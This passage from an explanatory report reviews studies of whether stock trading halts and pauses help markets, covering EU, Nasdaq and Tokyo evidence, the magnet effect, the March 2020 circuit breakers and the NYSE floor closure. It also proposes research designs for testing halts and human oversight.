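The two lists together contain 80 different faults, so about 20 are in neither. The real number is probably higher, because a fault big enough to make someone press the kill switch is also more likely to be in the register. Faults that nobody noticed won't be in either list. To find those, a firm would have to compare the orders that left its systems with the orders that customers and traders asked for, a check that the SEC found Knight didn't have.

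## Testing whether halts and human traders help

The record of NYSE's 2024 halt in Berkshire Hathaway can't show whether the halt helped, because nobody knows what the price would have done without it.

To measure a halt's effect, researchers would ideally compare the halted stock with the same stock in the same minute if trading had continued. They can't observe what would have happened without the halt, so they need a substitute, and the obvious substitutes are misleading. Trading halts when a stock's price is moving violently, so halted stocks already differ from other stocks before the halt begins. Suppose a stock is eight times as volatile as usual after a halt and would have been ten times as volatile without one. The halt cut volatility by a fifth, but an analyst who compares the stock with others that traded normally that day will conclude that halts make prices far more volatile.

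Comparing the same stock before and after the halt has the opposite flaw, because it can make the halt look more helpful than it is. A halt usually starts when the price is moving fastest, so the next ten minutes would tend to be calmer even if nobody intervened.

### Before-and-after studies

Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) compared trading before and after automatic halts in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. They found 8,896 halts on 20 EU trading venues between April and December 2016 and kept 4,250, excluding halts that came within ten minutes of another, halts near the open or close, and those with too little data. Volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before, and spreads were wider. The halts did not harm price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know.

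We would expect the first two results even without a halt. The ten minutes before a halt include the price move that triggered it. Spreads also stay wide after a sharp move when trading never stops, as Golub and colleagues found for mini flash crashes. Dropping repeated halts probably also makes the aftermath look calmer, since it removes the stocks whose prices kept moving.

Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main market halts a stock, trading on a second venue falls drastically while investors wait for the main market's auction price. Researchers therefore can't use the second venue to estimate how the stock would have traded without the halt.

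The US exchanges have assessed their own rules. According to the LULD Plan, they sent the SEC a first impact assessment in September 2014, and James Angel of Georgetown University prepared a supplement for them in May 2015. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of all the plan's members, cites such studies and work by the SEC's economists as evidence that the plan dampened volatility. The exchanges wrote the rules they were judging and would have had to replace them after an unfavorable finding. Their results may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to give more weight to outside studies with a clear comparison group.

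### Nasdaq pauses and earlier price moves

Economists can't tell from theory alone whether pauses help. A pause may give people time to absorb information and place orders, or it may only postpone the same volatility. The economist Lawrence Harris argued that pauses help when uninformed trading is moving the price and do harm when real information is moving it. If he is right, pauses should work best in flash crashes, because no news explains them.

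In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) compared trading pauses in Nasdaq stocks with large price moves from before US exchanges had automatic pauses for single stocks. They collected 1,513 pauses from June 2010 to June 2014 and kept the 195 with enough trading before and after the pause and no other pause within two hours. They matched these with 1,755 price moves in the same stocks from January 2009 to May 2010. Each move was larger than 5 percent in five minutes and went in the same direction as its matched pause.

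Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

**effect = (paused stock now − paused stock an hour before the pause) − (matched stock now − matched stock an hour before its move)**

If the spread widens from 4 cents to 9 around a pause and from 4 cents to 8 around the matched move, the estimated effect of the pause is to widen the spread by 1 cent.

After trading resumed, volatility was about twice as high as in the matched cases for around 30 minutes, and spreads were about 20 percent wider for an hour. Price discovery looked better during the pause, however. Traders later canceled about 70 percent of the orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times, so the orders probably reflected what people were willing to pay. The published version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), also concluded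 that pauses improve price discovery while they last but leave prices less stable afterwards.

The paused stocks already differed from the matched cases before the pauses, which weakens the comparison. Their volatility was higher during the previous 30 minutes, and their spreads were about 10 percent wider from roughly 45 minutes before. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to traders who expected a pause, but it could also mean that the two groups were never alike. The first version of the US rule, which the LULD Plan began to replace in April 2013, paused a stock only after a 10 percent move, while the matched moves had to pass only 5 percent. If the paused stocks had suffered larger shocks, they would have been more volatile before and after, even without a pause.

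### Tokyo pauses and the distance to the limit

In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) studied the 500 largest companies and property trusts on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2014 to March 2021. They concentrated on 77,528 pauses at the 9:00 a.m. opening and avoided comparing different periods. A pause begins when the opening auction would produce a price too far from the previous close. People can keep entering orders during the pause, and the exchange widens the permitted price range every three minutes until the auction price fits inside it. The median pause lasts three minutes.

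Tokyo sets these limits in yen for each range of share prices. As a result, the limit is about 1.5 percent away for some stocks and almost 3 percent away for others, for reasons that have little to do with how risky they are. If two similar stocks would both open 2 percent lower, only the one with the closer limit pauses. Kasahara and Yamada use that accident to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the shock. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

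**effect of a pause = difference in later volatility ÷ difference in the share of stocks that paused**

Suppose 12 percent of stocks with close limits pause, compared with 6 percent of those with distant limits, and later volatility averages 2 percent lower in the first group. The extra 6 pauses per 100 stocks account for the whole difference, so each pause cuts volatility by about a third (2 percent ÷ 0.06 ≈ 33 percent).

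The pauses were estimated to lower volatility by 31 percent in the 30 minutes after trading began and to narrow the spread by 0.076 percent of the share price, or 3.8 cents on a $50 stock. A simple comparison of paused stocks with the others, using the same data and controls, would have suggested that pauses raised volatility, because the paused stocks were more volatile.

Judging by the order records, the pauses helped by giving people time to enter limit orders against the price move. Many of these orders were at better prices than the auction would otherwise have produced. On March 13, 2020, Toyota's stock would have opened at 5,850 yen without a pause, down from 6,309. It opened nine minutes later at 5,926, a recovery ratio of 17 percent. The average ratio across all the pauses was about 14 percent.

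The method works only if the distance to the limit affects later volatility through pauses alone. Kasahara and Yamada adjusted for the smallest permitted price step, which also varies with the share price. They also dropped stocks that paused again within the 30 minutes. Dropping them may have removed the most volatile stocks from the group with close limits, but pauses after the opening were rare, so the bias is probably small.

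### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Volatility afterwards | Spread afterwards | Price discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaumie and colleagues | Ten minutes before and after 4,250 EU halts | Lower | Wider | Not harmed |
| Hautsch and Horvath | 195 Nasdaq pauses against 1,755 earlier price moves | About twice as high | About 20 percent wider | Better during the pause |
| Kasahara and Yamada | Tokyo stocks with close and distant limits | 31 percent lower | Narrower | Continues during the pause; opening price no better or worse |

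None of the three studies found lasting harm to price discovery. The two with comparison groups contradict each other on volatility and spreads. The Tokyo design is more convincing because it compares stocks under the same rules on the same days, but its result may not apply to US flash crashes. The stocks in that comparison paused because their limit happened to be close, usually after a move of a few percent at the opening, whereas a US pause follows a move of at least 5 percent in the middle of trading.

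Kasahara and Yamada suggest another reason, that the Nasdaq sample consisted mainly of small, thinly traded stocks. The 2017 version of Hautsch and Horvath's paper doesn't support this. They had to drop pauses with little trading, and they report that their sample leaned slightly toward large companies.

The benefit in Tokyo was also smaller after price falls, on days when the whole market moved sharply, and in stocks that had been very volatile the day before. Kasahara and Yamada think people are more reluctant to buy when the market is falling. If so, pauses help least in a crash like the one on May 6, 2010.

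US rules create a similar natural experiment that could help settle the disagreement. In Tier 2, a stock that closed at $3.01 has a 10 percent price band the next day, while one that closed at $2.99 has a 20 percent band. If both drop 12 percent in a minute and stay there, trading pauses only in the first. An analyst could use trade and quote data and the public halt lists to compare thousands of stock-days with previous closes just above and below $3.00. The result would apply only to low-priced stocks, but it would come from US pauses in the middle of the trading day.

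### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt can do harm before it starts if traders who fear being locked in hurry to sell. Their selling pushes the price toward the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Researchers call this the magnet effect, after a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) develops the idea for market-wide halts, using a model in which volatility climbs as the price nears the threshold. Kasahara and Yamada cite the paper as recent evidence for the magnet effect.

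On January 1, 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market fell far enough to trigger both on the first trading day, January 4. On January 7 the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. But the market was already under stress, and Guillaumie and colleagues offer the rush to sell only as a possible explanation.

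Evidence from single stocks is mixed. In the studies that Guillaumie and colleagues review, prices in Taiwan sped up clearly toward the upper limit but only weakly toward the lower one. In India, trading sped up toward the lower limit but not the upper one. Fear of being unable to sell would explain India's pattern better than Taiwan's.

Such studies also have a selection problem, because a price that reaches its limit is likely to have been moving quickly anyway. The analyst has to compare how much prices speed up at the same distance from the starting price with and without a limit. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak could make this comparison in the US because regulators introduced single-stock pauses in stages. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak found no self-fulfilling rush, and extreme price moves became rarer and smaller where the rule applied. Informed traders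 seemed to hold back as prices neared a limit.

Hautsch and Horvath, however, interpret their results as evidence that traders rush to trade before a pause, because volatility was higher before the pause than in the matched cases. Trading volume also began to rise about 20 minutes before the pause. But the number of shares waiting near the best prices was also about 25 percent higher, which fits poorly with traders leaving the market. Kasahara and Yamada saw no rush in Tokyo, but they studied an auction, where entering an order sooner doesn't make it trade sooner.

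Traders seem most likely to rush to sell before a halt when the halt would be long, the threshold is public and the market is already falling. A five-minute pause gives them much less reason to hurry than a halt for the rest of the day.

### The four market-wide halts of March 2020

US market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, each time after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges, has studied market-wide halts. According to a summary in the trade publication Global Trading, the study found that market conditions generally improved significantly after trading resumed, and that the evidence was inconsistent with a rush to sell before halts.

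This is another before-and-after comparison, and a better one is hard to find because every US stock halted at the same time. The study also compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with similar ones just outside it, and found no significant differences. Both groups had halted, so this shows that index membership made little difference, but it can't show what the halt did.

The result on whether traders rush to sell before a halt also rests on very little trading. Three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening, and the one on March 16 came almost immediately. Anyone who wanted to sell ahead of those halts would have had to sell before the market opened or on an earlier day. The four halts also happened within ten days, during the same panic, so they are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

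### When the NYSE closed its trading floor

These studies all concern automatic controls. The closest thing to a test of human presence began on March 23, 2020, when the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and moved to fully electronic trading. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) reports that the exchange reopened the floor on May 26, with restrictions.

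*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared how trading in NYSE-listed stocks changed when the exchange's floor closed with how it changed in Nasdaq-listed stocks, which had no trading floor. Spreads and pricing errors rose in the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a stock's price and the best estimate of its value. These errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. That is a small increase, since a typical error of 5 cents on a $50 stock would have become 5.1 to 5.3 cents.

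The comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both exchanges equally, which matters because markets were changing daily in March 2020. It can't remove shocks that hit one exchange's stocks harder, and the NYSE lists more banks and oil companies while Nasdaq lists more technology firms. Ringgenberg and colleagues also used differences between two partial reopenings to investigate why floor traders matter. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

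Giving floor brokers more access may not always improve prices. In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) compared closing auctions on the NYSE, which accepts late orders through floor brokers, with those on Nasdaq, which has no such arrangement. Closing price changes were more likely to reverse on the NYSE, which suggests that late orders can distort the closing price. Floor brokers can still improve prices during the day, even if some of the orders they bring to the close are badly timed.

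The floor study provides little evidence about emergency override, because floor traders' daily work is mostly finding buyers and sellers and deciding how to handle large orders. Closing the floor didn't take away anyone's kill switch, and exchange staff could still halt a stock. A firm's ability to stop a faulty program could therefore have been the same in April 2020 as in February.

To test emergency control directly, researchers would have to observe how people respond to faults. A firm could send its monitoring staff harmless test alerts at random times and record how many they noticed and how quickly they acted. It could randomly assign some shifts a shorter list of alerts, or a second person on duty, and compare the results. Such tests would be especially useful for failures like Citigroup's in 2022, where most of the delay came before anyone noticed the mistake.

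### A test using day and night trading

The new overnight session allows another test, because the same stocks will have automatic pauses by day and discretionary halts by night. Comparing what happens after similar price shocks in the two sessions could show whether the lack of automatic pauses at night matters.

The analyst should pick shocks before any limit applies, such as every fall of 4 percent within five minutes, rather than start from stocks that reached their bands. The night band is at least twice as wide as the day band for every stock, so a stock that reaches it has usually suffered a much bigger shock than one that reaches the day band. The analyst then matches the shocks by speed, company, news and whether other stocks fell too, and follows all of them, including those that didn't lead to a halt.

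One useful outcome is the value of badly priced trades in the next hour, meaning those more than 10 percent away from the next official close. It should be measured as a share of the stock's usual trading in that session. Night trading will probably look worse on this measure even without a crash, so the analyst needs a baseline from smaller shocks, such as falls of 2 percent, which seldom lead to a halt in either session:

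**extra harm at night = (night, 4 percent falls − night, 2 percent falls) − (day, 4 percent falls − day, 2 percent falls)**

Suppose badly priced trades make up 7 and 2 percent of usual trading at night, and 3 and 1 percent by day. The extra harm at night is (7 − 2) − (3 − 1), or 3 percentage points.

Thin liquidity is the main threat to this result. The baseline removes its effect only if a thin order book worsens small and large shocks by the same amount. It probably worsens large shocks more, because they use up the few waiting orders. Matching night shocks with daytime shocks in equally thinly traded stocks would help, although few stocks may trade that thinly during the day.

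If badly priced trades are more common at night, the wider 20 percent band could be the reason, and a narrower one might have prevented them without any halt. An analyst can partly check this by counting only the trades that a daytime band would have allowed.

People can enter orders during a daytime pause, which is how the Tokyo pauses seem to have helped, but exchanges must reject orders during an overnight halt. An overnight halt will also usually be much longer, which can matter a great deal. *Nasdaq trading halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) found that when stocks reopened after a news halt with only five minutes of quoting, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times normal. Stocks that reopened the next day didn't show the same pattern.

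The day-night comparison therefore tests two whole sets of rules. To learn whether staff make good decisions, the analyst has to compare overnight shocks that led to a halt with similar ones that didn't. Staff will probably halt trading in the worst cases, which would make their halts look harmful. If exchanges assign shifts without regard to market conditions, an analyst could use differences in how readily officials halt stocks to reduce this bias, much as the Tokyo study used the distance to the limit. Only the exchanges and the SEC would have the staffing records.

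The number of cases will limit what the comparison can show. Suppose a quarter supplies 30 halts and 30 decisions not to halt, and next-morning recovery ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then 0.5 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.13, so their average ratios would have to differ by about 0.26 to be distinguishable from chance. A full year of cases would reduce the required difference to about 0.13.

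Once moving night bands replace the fixed ones, an analyst may be able to make a cleaner comparison, between nights of similar liquidity before and after the change. It would still compare two periods, so it would have the same weakness as the Nasdaq study, and overnight trading may have grown a lot by then.
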